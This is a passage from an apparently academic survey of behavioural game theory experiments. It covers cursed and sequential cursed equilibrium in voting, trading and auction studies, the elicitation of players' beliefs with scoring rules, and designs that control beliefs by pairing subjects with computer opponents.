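In *Learning from Unrealized versus Realized Prices*, Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2021) studied the same difficulty in a market. In Cohen and Li's simplified notation, an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each of two traders gets a private signal between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the asset is worth 1 given that signal alone. Trader 1 sees a random starting price and buys or sells one unit. The price then moves halfway to 1 if she bought, or halfway to 0 if she sold. Trader 2 knows the starting price and this rule, and trades at the new price. In the simultaneous treatment, he submits a limit order, which buys at any price up to his limit and sells above it. In the sequential treatment, he sees the new price before he chooses.

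The new price reflects exactly what trader 1's choice reveals, so trader 2 should buy whenever his own signal is above 1/2 and sell whenever it is below, whatever the price. Suppose the starting price is 0.5, trader 1 buys, and the price rises to 0.75. If trader 2 has a signal of 0.6 and ignores what the purchase reveals, he thinks the asset is worth 0.6 and sells. But the purchase alone raises the probability that the asset is valuable to 0.75, and his signal raises it further to 0.82, so he should buy.

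Ngangoué and Weizsäcker counted only cases in which this naive choice differed from the best response to how people actually traded. The naive choice made up 37% of trades in the simultaneous treatment and 19% in the sequential one. A trader choosing at random would make it half the time, so even traders in the simultaneous treatment, who placed limit orders, showed some understanding of prices.

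### Auctions

In a common-value English auction, the price rises and rivals visibly drop out, so a bidder sees some evidence of their estimates while she can still act on it. According to Cohen and Li, bidders in Levin, Kagel and Richard (1996) used the drop-out prices to "(largely) overcome the winner's curse". This is weak evidence about how people learn from hypothetical actions, because bidders in a sealed-bid auction never see drop-out prices, so even fully rational bidders should bid differently in the two formats.

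The Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone claims the object, allows a cleaner comparison. Choosing the price at which to claim the object is equivalent to choosing a bid in a first-price sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Bayesian Nash equilibrium and cursed equilibrium therefore predict the same bids in both auctions. But Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2016) found that subjects bid less in the Dutch auction.

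Cohen and Li explain this with a version of SCE for auctions that run on a clock. As the price falls and nobody claims the object, a bidder learns that no rival has a very high estimate. Suppose two bidders each have a signal drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, and the object is worth the sum of the signals. In the Bayesian Nash equilibrium of both the sealed-bid and the Dutch auction, a bidder with a signal of 60 bids 60. A fully cursed bidder with the same signal expects the rival's signal to average 50 if she wins the sealed-bid auction, so she bids 80. In the Dutch auction, by the time the price reaches her bid, she knows the rival's signal is at most 60 and takes its average to be 30. She therefore waits until the price falls to 45, below the rational bid.

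Their theory also predicts that bidders in a rising-price auction will bid more than in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, even when they cannot see rivals drop out. Nobody had tested this prediction when they wrote the paper.

After voting and trading experiments, Cohen and Li turn to a 2019 auction study by Johannes Moser. Each of two bidders has a whole-number signal from 0 to 10 or from 50 to 60, and the object is worth the sum of the two signals. After a second-price auction, the subject learns whether her bid was higher than her rival's and may revise it. In Bayesian Nash equilibrium she bids twice her signal and has no reason to revise, because that bid is best whatever the rival's signal is. A fully cursed bidder in ordinary cursed equilibrium bids her signal plus 30, the rival's average signal, and does not revise either, because she thinks the rival's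 bid is unrelated to the rival's signal.

Subjects raised between 79% and 83% of bids, depending on the signal, after learning that their bid was not higher, and lowered between 42% and 90% after learning that it was. SCE predicts revisions in both directions. For example, a bidder with a signal of 5 starts at 35, raises her bid to about 43 if she was not the higher bidder, and cuts it to 7 if she was. However, the invitation to revise may itself have prompted some changes. Measuring how many would require a group that received an uninformative message.

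### What the gaps contradict

| Task | Informative event | Bayesian Nash equilibrium | Fully cursed equilibrium | CSE | Fully cursed SCE | Correct in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | imagined | correct | naive | naive if χ is high | naive | 22% of subjects |
| Voting | seen | correct | naive | naive if χ is high | correct | 76% of subjects |
| Trading | imagined | correct | naive | naive if χ is high | naive | 63% of choices |
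| Trading | seen | correct | naive | naive if χ is high | correct | 81% of choices |

A rational player makes the same inference whether she imagines an event or sees it, so Bayesian Nash equilibrium predicts no gap. Ordinary cursed equilibrium also predicts no gap, because it treats both versions as the same simultaneous choice of plans. Partial cursedness does not produce one either. Cohen and Li note that, for any jar and any q, a voter is naive in both treatments if her cursedness is above a single cutoff and correct in both if it is below.

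CSE handles sequential moves, but it gives the same cutoff in both treatments. With seven red balls and q = 1/2, a rational voter who sees the computers disagree is certain that the ball is blue, while a cursed voter puts probability 0.7χ on red, because her prior was 0.7. She votes red if 0.7χ exceeds 1/2, so χ must be above 5/7. The cutoff is the same if she has to vote before seeing the computers' votes. Each subject therefore votes the same way in both treatments, whatever the distribution of χ across subjects. CSE could produce a gap only if seeing the votes lowered χ, which the theory does not explain. The same argument applies to the trading experiment, but CSE does not cover Moser's auction, because bidders do not see each other's bids.

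Under SCE, the subject who votes first treats the computers' votes as unrelated to the ball and relies on the jar. After seeing the votes, she draws the correct conclusion from them. Cohen and Li, whose paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2026, say in their slides that, as far as they know, no other solution concept makes these predictions for both voting and trading.

A further treatment in the 2012 version of the voting paper supports SCE over ordinary cursed equilibrium. Each subject voted alongside two computers that had no information about the ball, and earned $2 if at least one of the three votes matched the ball's colour. The first computer voted red with probability q. The second computer's vote depended on the first's, and was always red if the first was blue. At least one computer therefore always voted red, so a subject could guarantee the $2 by voting blue. Esponda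 and Vespa found that 65% of subjects failed to see this.

Ordinary cursed equilibrium predicts no mistake here, because its players neglect only the link between actions and private information, and the computers had no private information. SCE players also neglect how one opponent's action depends on another's. With eight red balls and q = 1/2, a fully cursed subject thinks that both computers vote blue with probability 1/8. She estimates her chance of winning at 0.925 if she votes red and 0.9 if she votes blue, so she votes red.

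Fong and colleagues give a game that tests this kind of neglect alone. Players 1 and 2 each have a type, b or r, and earn money by naming it. Their types match with probability 0.8. Player 3 earns 1 by naming the same letter as the others if they agree, or by saying m if they disagree. Player 3 therefore wins with probability 0.4 by naming a letter and 0.2 by saying m. CSE predicts that player 3 names a letter, as a rational player would. A fully cursed SCE player treats the others' choices as independent, so they believe they would win with probability 0.25 by naming a letter and 0.5 by saying m, and they say m.

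SCE explains the direction of the gaps better than their size. If everyone were fully cursed, nobody would vote correctly in the simultaneous treatment and everybody would in the sequential one. Assuming that about a fifth of subjects always reason correctly would fit the simultaneous result, but it wouldn't explain why a quarter voted incorrectly after seeing the votes. SCE also doesn't explain why some naive voters followed the computers rather than the jar.

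It also leaves out how people describe a problem to themselves. Cohen and Li cite later work by Esponda and Vespa, who reworded standard decision problems to draw attention to the cases in which a choice matters and found that subjects then chose more rationally. Part of the difficulty may also come from comparing outcomes rather than imagining them, since a subject who votes first has to consider several at once. Aina, Amelio and Brütt's *Contingent Belief Updating* (2023) describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of reasoning about information one has not yet seen from the effect of comparing several possibilities.

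### Misreading actions already seen

The 24% of voters who failed after seeing the computers disagree behaved as CSE describes. The same may be true of the players in Lin's step-by-step treatment who saw a dirty face, watched their partner wait and still did not claim, although SCE predicts that they would. Neither result proves that CSE is right, because the voters could have made random errors and the dirty-faces players could have had doubts about their partner.

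Fong and colleagues apply CSE to signalling, reputation, the dirty-faces game and durable-goods monopoly, and argue that laboratory evidence supports it. The signalling evidence is less decisive than it first appears. CSE explains the senders' choices in Brandts and Holt's game BH 3 with receivers who always answer C.

SCE can produce the same sender choices with receivers who learn correctly. Suppose that type 1 sends I, type 2 sends S, and the receiver answers I with C and S with D. Type 2 gets 15 and could get 30 by switching to I. But under SCE, a fully cursed type 2 expects the receiver to answer D whatever he sends, so he thinks I would give him 0 and stays with S. In BH 4, SCE also allows both types to send S. Only the receivers' choices would distinguish the models, because in BH 3 a highly cursed receiver answers S with C under CSE and with D under SCE.

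A takeover game with private information on both sides offers a similar opportunity. Tan (2025), in *The Winner's Curse in a Takeover Game with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, applies CSE to such a game with one buyer and one seller. In the theory, the inequality of their information and the size of the stakes affect how much information passes between them and how efficient their trades are. Tan runs one experiment on the inequality of information and another on whether experience in different roles changes cursed behaviour.

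If the buyer bids first, the seller may learn something from her bid, and she may learn something from his acceptance. He sees the bid before he answers, but she has to imagine the acceptance when she bids. Buyers who pay too much would fit either model, while sellers who respond too little to an informative bid would fit CSE but not SCE. The sellers' behaviour therefore provides the stronger test in a game of this kind.

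### One experiment for both models

Cohen and Li illustrate changes of plan with an example that would make a good experiment. Groucho can apply to join a club, which knows whether he would enjoy it. With probability 1/3 he would lose 2 by being a member, and the club wants him. With probability 2/3 he would gain 2, and the club does not want him. If it accepts him, he can stay or resign, and resigning costs him 1. He gets 0 if he does not apply or the club refuses him. Since the club accepts him only when he would dislike it, he should not apply.

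A fully cursed Groucho applies under either model. He thinks that the club accepts him a third of the time whether or not he would enjoy it, so he expects 1/9 × (−2) + 2/9 × 2 = 2/9. Once he is in, under SCE he realises what the acceptance means and resigns, whereas under CSE he learns nothing from it, still thinks he will probably enjoy the club, and stays. Under both models he applies if his cursedness is at least 3/4. Raising the gain from 2 to 10 lowers this cutoff to 1/4, so an experimenter could also detect mildly cursed subjects.

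Some subjects might apply by accident and then resign. To identify them, the experimenter could add a treatment in which the club first announces whether it would accept Groucho and he then decides whether to join. A subject who follows SCE applies when he has to imagine the club's answer but declines to join once he has heard it. A sufficiently cursed subject who follows CSE joins in both cases.

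In the broadcaster game, a listener who goes in earns α if the state is good and loses 1 if it is bad. This game could measure how strongly each kind of error affects a person. In one treatment, she would hear "good" before choosing. In the other, she would choose first, and her choice would take effect only if the announcement is "good". A rational listener goes in for any positive α in both treatments.

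The experimenter could raise α in small steps to find the reward at which each listener first goes in. CSE predicts the same switching point in both treatments, χ/(2 − χ), which is 1/3 when χ is 1/2. SCE predicts a switching point of φ/(2 − φ) if the listener chooses before the announcement, but predicts that any positive reward is enough once she has heard it. A listener who needs a reward of 0.5 before the announcement and 0.1 after it would show both errors, and the two rewards would indicate how much each error contributes.

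## Asking players what they believe

Experimenters can also ask players for their beliefs and pay them for accuracy. The answers can show where a player departs from equilibrium, provided she reports honestly and the questions do not change how she plays.

### Paying for honest answers

A *scoring rule* turns a stated belief and the eventual outcome into a payment. De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, used the common quadratic rule. A good is worth either 0 or 100, and a subject states a number a from 0 to 100, the percentage chance that it is worth 100. If its true value is V, she earns

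100 − 0.01(V − a)².

Suppose she thinks the chance is 70%. If she says 70, she earns 91 when the good is worth 100 and 51 when it is worth nothing, or 79 on average. If she says 100, she averages 70, and if she says 50, she gets 75 for certain. Reporting her true belief gives her the highest average, but small misstatements lower it only slightly. An answer that is d points off reduces her average by 0.01d², so if she says 60, she still averages 78.

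A cautious subject might prefer the certain 75. To prevent this, experimenters can let the score determine her chance of winning a fixed prize, as Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) did in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. Because there are only two possible payments, anyone who wants the best chance of the larger one should report honestly, whatever her attitude to risk.

### Three tests, and the questions they need

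An experimenter can test mutual consistency by comparing a player's forecast of the others' actions with what they do. She can test Bayesian inference by comparing the player's revised belief with the one Bayes' rule gives, and best response by comparing the player's choice with the best reply to that player's belief.

Different questions reveal different things about players' beliefs. Suppose Ann sees that Bob's face is dirty, each face is dirty with probability 2/3, and Bob waits in period 1. The table shows the answers she would give under four ways of reasoning, with levels drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5 and a cursedness χ of 1/3.

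| How Ann reasons | Chance that Bob claims if he sees a clean face | Chance that Bob claims if he sees a dirty face | Chance that her face is dirty, after he waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in equilibrium | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Level 2 in the cognitive hierarchy | 80% | 20% | 89% |
| Cursed: knows Bob's strategy but learns too little | 100% | 0% | 89% |
| Cursed: misperceives Bob's strategy | 78% | 11% | 89% |

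An experimenter who asked Ann only about her own face could not tell the last three apart. If he also asked her what Bob would do, he could apply Bayes' rule to her forecast. A forecast of 80% and 20% implies a belief of 89%, so a level-2 Ann has updated correctly from a wrong forecast. A forecast of 100% and 0% implies 100%, so if Ann answers 89% she has learned too little. Her forecast would also help to settle which of Fong, Lin and Palfrey's two descriptions of a cursed player is better, though a player who misperceives strategies would be hard to distinguish from a level-2 player.

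### A crisis game with private types

Few experiments have asked players about each other's types during a game with several stages. In the most direct, *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Tingley and Wang, 2010), 96 students played a version of the crisis game in which both sides have a private type. Each player's type is a number, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around 0, that raises or lowers that player's own payoff from a fight.

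Player 1 either enters or keeps the status quo, which gives both players 0. If he enters, player 2 either concedes, which gives him 0.5 and her −0.3, or resists. If she resists, player 1 either fights or backs down. Fighting gives each player 0.5 plus their own type. If he backs down, she gets 0.5 and he loses 0.1 in one treatment and 0.3 in the other. After seeing a move, the player who observed it states a best guess E of the opponent's type X and earns 0.5 − 0.1(E − X)² for the guess.

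When backing down costs 0.1, every player 1 enters in equilibrium, so player 2 learns nothing from entry and her guess of player 1's type should stay at 0. When it costs 0.3, only types above −0.72 enter, so her guess should rise to their average, 0.94.

The average guess after entry was 0.58 with the low cost and 0.77 with the high one. The difference is statistically significant and has the predicted sign, but it is only a fifth of the predicted size. Tingley and Wang conclude that subjects updated conservatively compared with rational expectations. The guess of 0.58 is too high for equilibrium, but it need not have been a mistake, because entry was a sign of strength if some weak player 1s stayed out.

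Player 1s' beliefs about player 2 also moved in the right direction, as they rated opponents who resisted more highly than those who conceded. Equilibrium predicts higher guesses in the high-cost treatment after either response, but the data did not clearly show this.

Tingley and Wang did not ask subjects what each type would do, so their data cannot show whether player 2s misjudged who enters or drew too weak a conclusion from a correct forecast. Their data cover only the last column of the table above.

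Tingley and Wang also report that 91% of player 2s' decisions in the low-cost treatment and 95% in the high-cost one were best replies to their stated beliefs, assuming that player 1s fight as in equilibrium. These rates are limited evidence that players act on their beliefs, because 69% of player 2s have a type for which resisting is the best reply whatever they believe. If player 2 expects a fight with probability f, resisting gives her 0.5 plus f times her type, which beats the −0.3 from conceding for every type above −0.8. They acknowledge that the best choice is the same over wide ranges of beliefs.

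### Learning from another person's guess

In social-learning experiments, people act in turn, each with some private information. They see what earlier people chose but not what those people knew. Nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's choice, so other people's choices matter to a player only for the information they reveal.

De Filippis and colleagues ran such an experiment with 119 students at University College London. The first student sees a coloured ball that indicates the value of the good correctly 70% of the time, and states a number under the rule above. The next student sees only that number and states her own. She then sees her own ball and states a number again.

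Only 3.5% of first movers' numbers were on the wrong side of 50, so a number above 50 was nearly as informative as the ball itself and should have raised the next student's belief to about 69%. The median student came close to this, but students discounted cautious predecessors. After a number between 50 and 67, the median answer corresponds to a belief of only about 60%. Students seem to have expected more errors where errors cost less, as in quantal response, but De Filippis and colleagues point out that the students greatly overestimated the error rate.

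The answers given after the second ball provide a direct test of Bayes' rule, because the test does not depend on whether the student judged her predecessor correctly. Any doubt about him is already part of her earlier belief, so her own ball should count equally whether it confirms or contradicts that belief. De Filippis and colleagues measure the ball's influence as a weight, which is 1 if she follows Bayes' rule and 2 if she reacts as though she had seen two such balls.

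| What the student learned before her last ball | Median weight if the ball confirms her belief | Median weight if it contradicts her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Another student's number | 0.96 | 1.70 |
| A ball she saw herself | 1.30 | 1.00 |

A student who had reached 70% from her predecessor's number should return to 50% after a contradicting ball. If she gives that ball a weight of 1.70, she drops to 36%. The 36 students in the control treatment, who saw two balls and had no predecessor, did not overreact to contradiction, so the overreaction seems to come from how people think about each other.

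De Filippis and colleagues propose that a student who sees a contradicting ball decides her predecessor was unreliable and stops trusting the number she had just accepted. They tested this with 56 other students, asking second movers how likely it was that the first mover had seen the ball indicating a value of 100. When the first mover's number was above 50, the median answer was around 90%. After a contradicting ball, the most common answer was 50%, though the likelihood should have fallen only to 87%, because two balls that are each right 70% of the time often disagree.

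This is unusually clear evidence of faulty inference, since no belief about the predecessor's competence could justify it. It is also hard to reconcile with the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, in which players update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule. Like cursed players, the students give too little weight to another person's action, but only when their own information conflicts with it.

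### After a move that nobody should make

Sequential equilibrium treats an unexpected move as a small mistake that doesn't help predict what the same player will do next. Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026), in *Off-Path Beliefs*, asked whether people see such moves this way and whether they are right to do so.

Participants first chose between two sums of money, such as £0.95 and £1.05. Later they chose between two boxes, each containing two sums, and took one sum from the box they chose. Picking the wrong box, the one whose larger sum is lower, is an off-path move because nobody who wants money should do it. Participants took the smaller sum in 2.37% of the simple choices and picked the wrong box in 5.73% of cases. Those who picked the wrong box were then over 10 percentage points more likely to take the smaller sum. Some people make more mistakes than others, and those who pick the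 wrong box tend to be among them.

Other participants predicted these choices for pay. They overestimated how often people make mistakes and how strongly mistakes depend on the money at stake. They expected more errors after someone picked a wrong box, but used only about a ninth of the information in that choice. More than one in eight always gave the wrong box a zero probability of being picked. When asked what someone who had picked it would do next, these participants expected no more errors than usual.

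Their view matches the treatment of mistakes in sequential equilibrium, but the choices contradict it. The cognitive hierarchy model correctly predicts that one bad move makes another more likely, but it overstates the effect. Its players would conclude that anyone who picked the wrong box chooses at random and so would take the smaller sum half the time. The experiment had no opponents and no private information, so it measures how people interpret mistakes outside a strategic setting. *On the beliefs off the path* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2014) studies a game, but it estimates belief rules with a learning model. It finds that subjects moved gradually from level 1 to level 2 and then to equilibrium.

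### Forecasting a partner's next move

Aoyagi and colleagues asked 302 subjects for their beliefs as they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a round, each player earns 51 if both cooperate and 39 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 63 and the other player earns 22. For some subjects, the game lasted exactly eight rounds. For the others, each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. The game has no types, but a player does not know her partner's strategy and can learn about it during play.

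Across all rounds of late games, average forecasts differed from the actual rate of cooperation by less than one point in the eight-round game and by two points over the first eight rounds of the open-ended game. Subjects who cooperated in round 1 and met a defector lowered their forecast of cooperation by more than 40 points on average.

Subjects also looked ahead. After seven rounds in which both players had cooperated, the average subject put the chance of further cooperation above 95% in the open-ended game but below 60% in the eight-round game. This counts in favour of mutual consistency, since subjects could not have reached these forecasts by assuming that partners repeat their past actions.

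Subjects still overestimated cooperation by 9.5 points in round 7 of the eight-round game, where, as in the crisis game, a modest error in a player's forecast can reverse her best choice. A player who is sure that her partner will cooperate in round 7 and punish a defection in round 8 gains 12 by defecting in round 7, but loses 24 if the partner would otherwise have cooperated in round 8. She should therefore keep cooperating if she puts the chance of that cooperation above one half. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that for 80% of subjects, the best reply to their own beliefs involved more cooperation than the best reply to the actual population.

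### Acting on stated beliefs

Aoyagi and colleagues used each subject's choices to estimate her strategy, and her forecasts to estimate her beliefs about other players' strategies. Most subjects' strategies were the best reply to their beliefs, or close to it. The exceptions included the 12% who always defected in the eight-round game and the 11% who always cooperated in the open-ended game. Given the defectors' own forecasts, always defecting was nearly the worst strategy.

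In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) avoided the estimation. Their 394 students played 25 open-ended prisoner's dilemmas, choosing one of ten complete strategies each time. In the first and last games, they also stated how common they thought each strategy was. In the first game, about a quarter chose an exact best reply to their stated beliefs, and about half chose a strategy that would earn at least 95% as much as the best reply.

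Results from games that people play only once are mixed. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) found that players often do not best respond to the beliefs they state, while other researchers have found that most do, at least in simple games. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, found that players acted on their stated beliefs less often in the usual centipede game, where passing increases the pair's total payoff, than in a version with a fixed total. Some players who pass when they expect to earn more by stopping may do so out of generosity rather than confusion.

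Stated beliefs can also reveal why two people made the same choice. One of Gill and Rosokha's subjects might always defect because she thinks that others pick strategies at random, as a level-1 player does, and another because she expects others to defect, as a level-2 player would. Gill and Rosokha classified subjects by whether choices and beliefs together fitted each level:

| Fits | First game | Last game |
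|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

The shift from level 1 to level 2 suggests that experience deepens reasoning, and subjects who scored higher on a test of logical pattern recognition were more likely to be level 2 than level 1. But the classification left about 60% or more of subjects unassigned, even though Gill and Rosokha set its allowance for errors at the size that assigned the most subjects to exactly one level. A level-1 belief is also hard to distinguish from ignorance, because a subject who has no idea what others will do might give each of the ten strategies a 10% chance.

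### How the questions can mislead

Asking players about their beliefs may change the behaviour those beliefs are supposed to explain. According to *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), Rutström and Wilcox compared paid and unpaid belief questions in a repeated game in 2009 and found that paying affected play. This may have been more because payment changed how subjects thought than because it gave them a financial motive to play differently.

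Paying players for accurate predictions can also distort what they report or do. In the crisis game, player 2 loses 2 if she escalates against a strong opponent. If the experimenter also pays her for predicting his strength, she can insure against that loss by overstating the chance that he is strong. Paying for only one of the two tasks, drawn at random, removes this motive. In Tingley and Wang's experiment, player 1 had an extra reason to enter, because entering let him see his opponent's response and so earn more from his guess about her. Tingley and Wang judged the extra earnings too small to affect their comparisons between treatments.

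Aoyagi and colleagues tried to limit such effects by not mentioning beliefs until subjects had played four repeated games. Cooperation in round 1 did not change significantly when the questions began, and cooperation in the eight-round game matched the level in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs and no questions. These results are reassuring about experienced players, but they don't show whether questions would make beginners think harder about their partners.

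Stated beliefs are also noisy. In De Filippis and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen a single ball indicating a value of 100 should have reported 70, but just over a third came within five points of it. About 9% stayed at 50, and 13% said 100. Such noise can make a consistent player look inconsistent. If player 2 in the crisis game thinks there is a 70% chance that her opponent is strong, she should concede. If she concedes but reports 60%, the experimenter will conclude that she ignored her own belief.

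The opposite error is possible when subjects state their beliefs after choosing, as they did in each round of Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment and in Gill and Rosokha's first game. The question can't influence that choice, but subjects may report whatever beliefs make it look sensible. Aoyagi and colleagues found that subjects tended to overestimate how many others used their own strategy. That could mean that people choose strategies to suit their beliefs, assume others resemble them, or justify themselves afterwards. Self-justification cannot fully explain the pattern, because the subjects who always defected in the eight-round game reported beliefs that made their choice look bad.

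Gonçalves and colleagues avoided both problems by asking one group to choose and another to predict, so predicting could not influence the choices and players could not use their predictions to justify what they had chosen. The drawback is that the beliefs come from observers, who may think less carefully about a decision than the people making it.

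## Replacing the opponent with a computer

An experimenter can tell a player her opponent's strategy instead of asking her to forecast it. Suppose player 2 in the crisis game is told that a computer will play player 1 and follow the equilibrium strategy, except that its weak type will threaten 40% of the time. After a threat, the probability that her opponent is strong is 0.71, as in the earlier calculation, so she should concede. If she escalates even though she knows the strategy, she has either inferred the wrong probability from the threat or failed to act on the right one.

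Running the same game with people as player 1 gives a comparison. If 50% of player 2s escalated against people who played just like the program, and 30% escalated against the program, mistaken forecasts would account for 20 percentage points and the other 30 would need a different explanation.

Holt and Sherman's buyers and Esponda and Vespa's voters knew the rule their computers followed, so their mistakes cannot have come from misjudging other people. Other researchers have told subjects only that the computer is rational, or have made it copy the subjects' own earlier choices.

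### Dirty faces with a rational partner

Grehl and Tutić (2015), in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, ran the dirty-faces game with 269 subjects in Leipzig, who played both with an algorithm and with each other. The groups had four to six players, each of type X (dirty) or O (clean), and in every turn each player announced X, O or "I don't know my type". Grehl and Tutić told subjects that the algorithm would work out its own type correctly and assume that the subjects did the same.

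A correct announcement earned a lottery ticket for €0.50. The ticket's chance of winning started at 100% and fell by 5 points each time the player said she didn't know. A player who never named a type got a 60% ticket, so guessing at even odds gave her a lower chance of winning than never guessing.

As in the two-player game, an X-player who sees no other X can announce her type at once, and each X she sees adds a step of reasoning. The table shows the share of X-players who solved the game. A group of 193 subjects played with the algorithm first, and the other group of 76 played with people first.

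| Other X-players in view | Algorithm, played first | People, played after the algorithm | People, played first | Algorithm, played after people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 77% | 81% | 95% |
| One | 40% | 72% | 40% | 52% |
| Two | 11% | 17% | 9% | 11% |
| Three | 7% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Among X-players new to the game, 40% succeeded with one other X in view and about 10% with two, whether their partners were people or algorithms. Grehl and Tutić also fitted a statistical model to all the games and found no effect of partner type. They concluded that beliefs about other players' rationality are "completely irrelevant" in this game.

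However, the payoffs left little room for such beliefs to affect choices. Suppose an X-player sees one other X, who says in turn 1 that he doesn't know his type. Saying X in turn 2 would earn her a 95% ticket if she is right, against 60% for never naming her type, so she should say X if she is at least 63% sure. If she started at even odds, she will be that sure unless she thinks players who see no X fail to speak up more than 58% of the time. Only about a fifth of those players failed to speak up, so a subject with realistic doubts about her partner should have made the same choice as one with no doubts.

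Grehl and Tutić also left out games in which an X-player had made a visible mistake, because theory usually does not determine what a rational player should conclude from one. Subjects had the most reason to distrust their partners in these games.

Subjects may also not have reasoned far enough for their beliefs about partners to matter. Grehl and Tutić suggest that the game may be too complex for inexperienced people to think about their partners' rationality at all. The same subjects played a counting race against an algorithm, in which the two sides took turns adding small numbers and the first to reach a set total won. The subject always started in a winning position, so she did not need to predict her opponent. Even so, 87% could reliably win only races that took at most two correct moves, 6% could manage three, and nobody managed four.

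Two experiments by Ralph-Christopher Bayer and Ludovic Renou give somewhat different results. In *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory* (2016), they used a computerised dirty-faces game and found that subjects managed two to three steps of reasoning on average. They note that this is more than in studies that do not control for beliefs about others or for social preferences. Their later paper, *Interacting with Man or Machine*, found that subjects did much better with human partners on simple tasks and better with computer partners on difficult ones.

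Bayer and Renou then paired subjects with human experts, and concluded that the differences arose because subjects knew that the computer reasoned correctly, not because it wasn't human. Doubts about the partner therefore seem to explain some of the failures on difficult tasks. The result for simple tasks is harder to explain, because if mistaken beliefs about partners were the only problem, knowing that a partner reasons correctly should never make anyone do worse.

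### Robots and recorded choices

Replacing a human opponent with a computer may change more than subjects' beliefs about how the opponent will play, because subjects may also care what a person earns. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, removed social motives from both of the treatments they compared. In the robot treatment, 293 students in Taiwan played against rational computers. In the history treatment, the students played against choices that other subjects had already made in the robot treatment, so they could not affect another person's earnings.

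The subjects played two kinds of game with simultaneous moves and no private information. In the *ring game*, each of four players has three actions, and her payoff depends on her own action and the next player's action in the ring. Player 4 has one action that is best whatever the others do. Player 3 can find her best action by working out player 4's. Player 2 needs one more step, and player 1 needs four steps in all. Every subject played in all four positions.

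In the *guessing game*, two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and each earns more the closer her number is to a known fraction of the other's. If the fraction is 1/2, no rational player chooses more than 50. A rational player who expects a rational opponent chooses at most 25, and one who also thinks her opponent expects a rational opponent chooses at most 13. In equilibrium both choose 1.

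Chen and colleagues told subjects that the computers aimed to earn as much as possible, believed every participant had the same aim, and believed every participant knew this about the computers. They did not tell subjects what the computers would choose.

Over 97% of subjects chose correctly as player 4, where they did not need to predict anyone, whether they faced robots or recorded choices. In the other positions, the equilibrium choice was 10 to 15 percentage points more common against robots. In the guessing games, the share of subjects who chose 1 was 13 to 16 percentage points higher against robots. Chen and colleagues also classified subjects by how many steps of reasoning their choices were consistent with, up to four. In the guessing games, 30% reached four steps against robots and 16% against recorded choices.

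Most subjects still fell short of perfect reasoning when they had every reason to expect it from their opponents. Chen and colleagues took the lower of each subject's levels in the two games, and by this measure about 70% stayed below the third level against robots. The researchers also cite an experiment by Bosch-Rosa and Meissner in which each subject played both sides of a two-person guessing game and received both payoffs. These subjects could hardly be unsure what their opponents would do, yet 69% missed the equilibrium.

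Most people seem able to find a simple best reply. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), 59 of 72 subjects chose the best reply in a guessing contest against computers whose play they knew. People have more trouble when they must work out the opponent's choice from the opponent's incentives, or infer what that choice reveals.

Controlling beliefs also made subjects somewhat more consistent. Against robots, 38% showed the same level in both games, 6 points more than if their levels in the two games had been unrelated. Against recorded choices, the share did not differ significantly from chance. But the middle levels may not reflect a particular number of steps of reasoning. A simpler classification predicted behaviour from one game to the other better. It divided people into those who choose at random, those who only avoid plainly bad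 options and those who play the equilibrium.

### Bidding against one's own past bids

Unlike the ring and guessing games, auctions involve private information, so they can be used to test whether people misread what actions reveal. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, removed the human opponent from the takeover game and found that buyers still overpaid. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, objected that without a human version for comparison, this design could not show whether beliefs about others make the curse worse.

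In their own experiment, two bidders in an auction each get a whole-number signal from 0 to 10, and the object is worth the higher signal to both. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. A bidder with a signal of 4 who ignores what winning reveals expects the object to be worth 5.9 and bids that much. A level-1 player does the same if she thinks her rival bids at random.

If a bidder with a signal of 4 bids 5.9 instead of 4, the result changes only when her rival's bid is between those numbers. She then wins and pays his bid. If he never bids below his signal, the object is worth no more than that price, so she gains nothing and may lose money. Overbidding can therefore be profitable only if rivals sometimes bid below their signals. Otherwise, a bidder should bid exactly her signal.

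In the first part, each subject bid once for every signal, without feedback. In the second, she bid against a computer that used her own bids from the first part. A subject who had always overbid in the first part now faced an opponent that always overbid, so bidding her signal was a best reply. Ivanov and colleagues ran three treatments: a baseline, one that showed subjects their earlier bids during the second part, and one that banned bids below the signal in both parts. In the table, overbidders are subjects who bid above their signal, but no more than 10, in at least 6 of 11 auctions.

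| Treatment | Subjects | Overbidders in part 1 | Of these, still overbidders in part 2 | Of these, bid their signal or less in part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62 | 25 | 14 | 6 |
| Own earlier bids shown | 46 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| No bids below the signal | 26 | 19 | 14 | 3 |

Subjects who remained overbidders did not lower their bids. Only 15% to 23% of their bids in part 2, depending on the treatment, were best replies to their own earlier behaviour, and they lost about $3 each in expected profit. The treatment that banned low bids is a separate test, because under the ban no belief can make overbidding more profitable than bidding one's signal. Overbids in part 1 of that treatment were about as high as in the other two treatments, and no less frequent.

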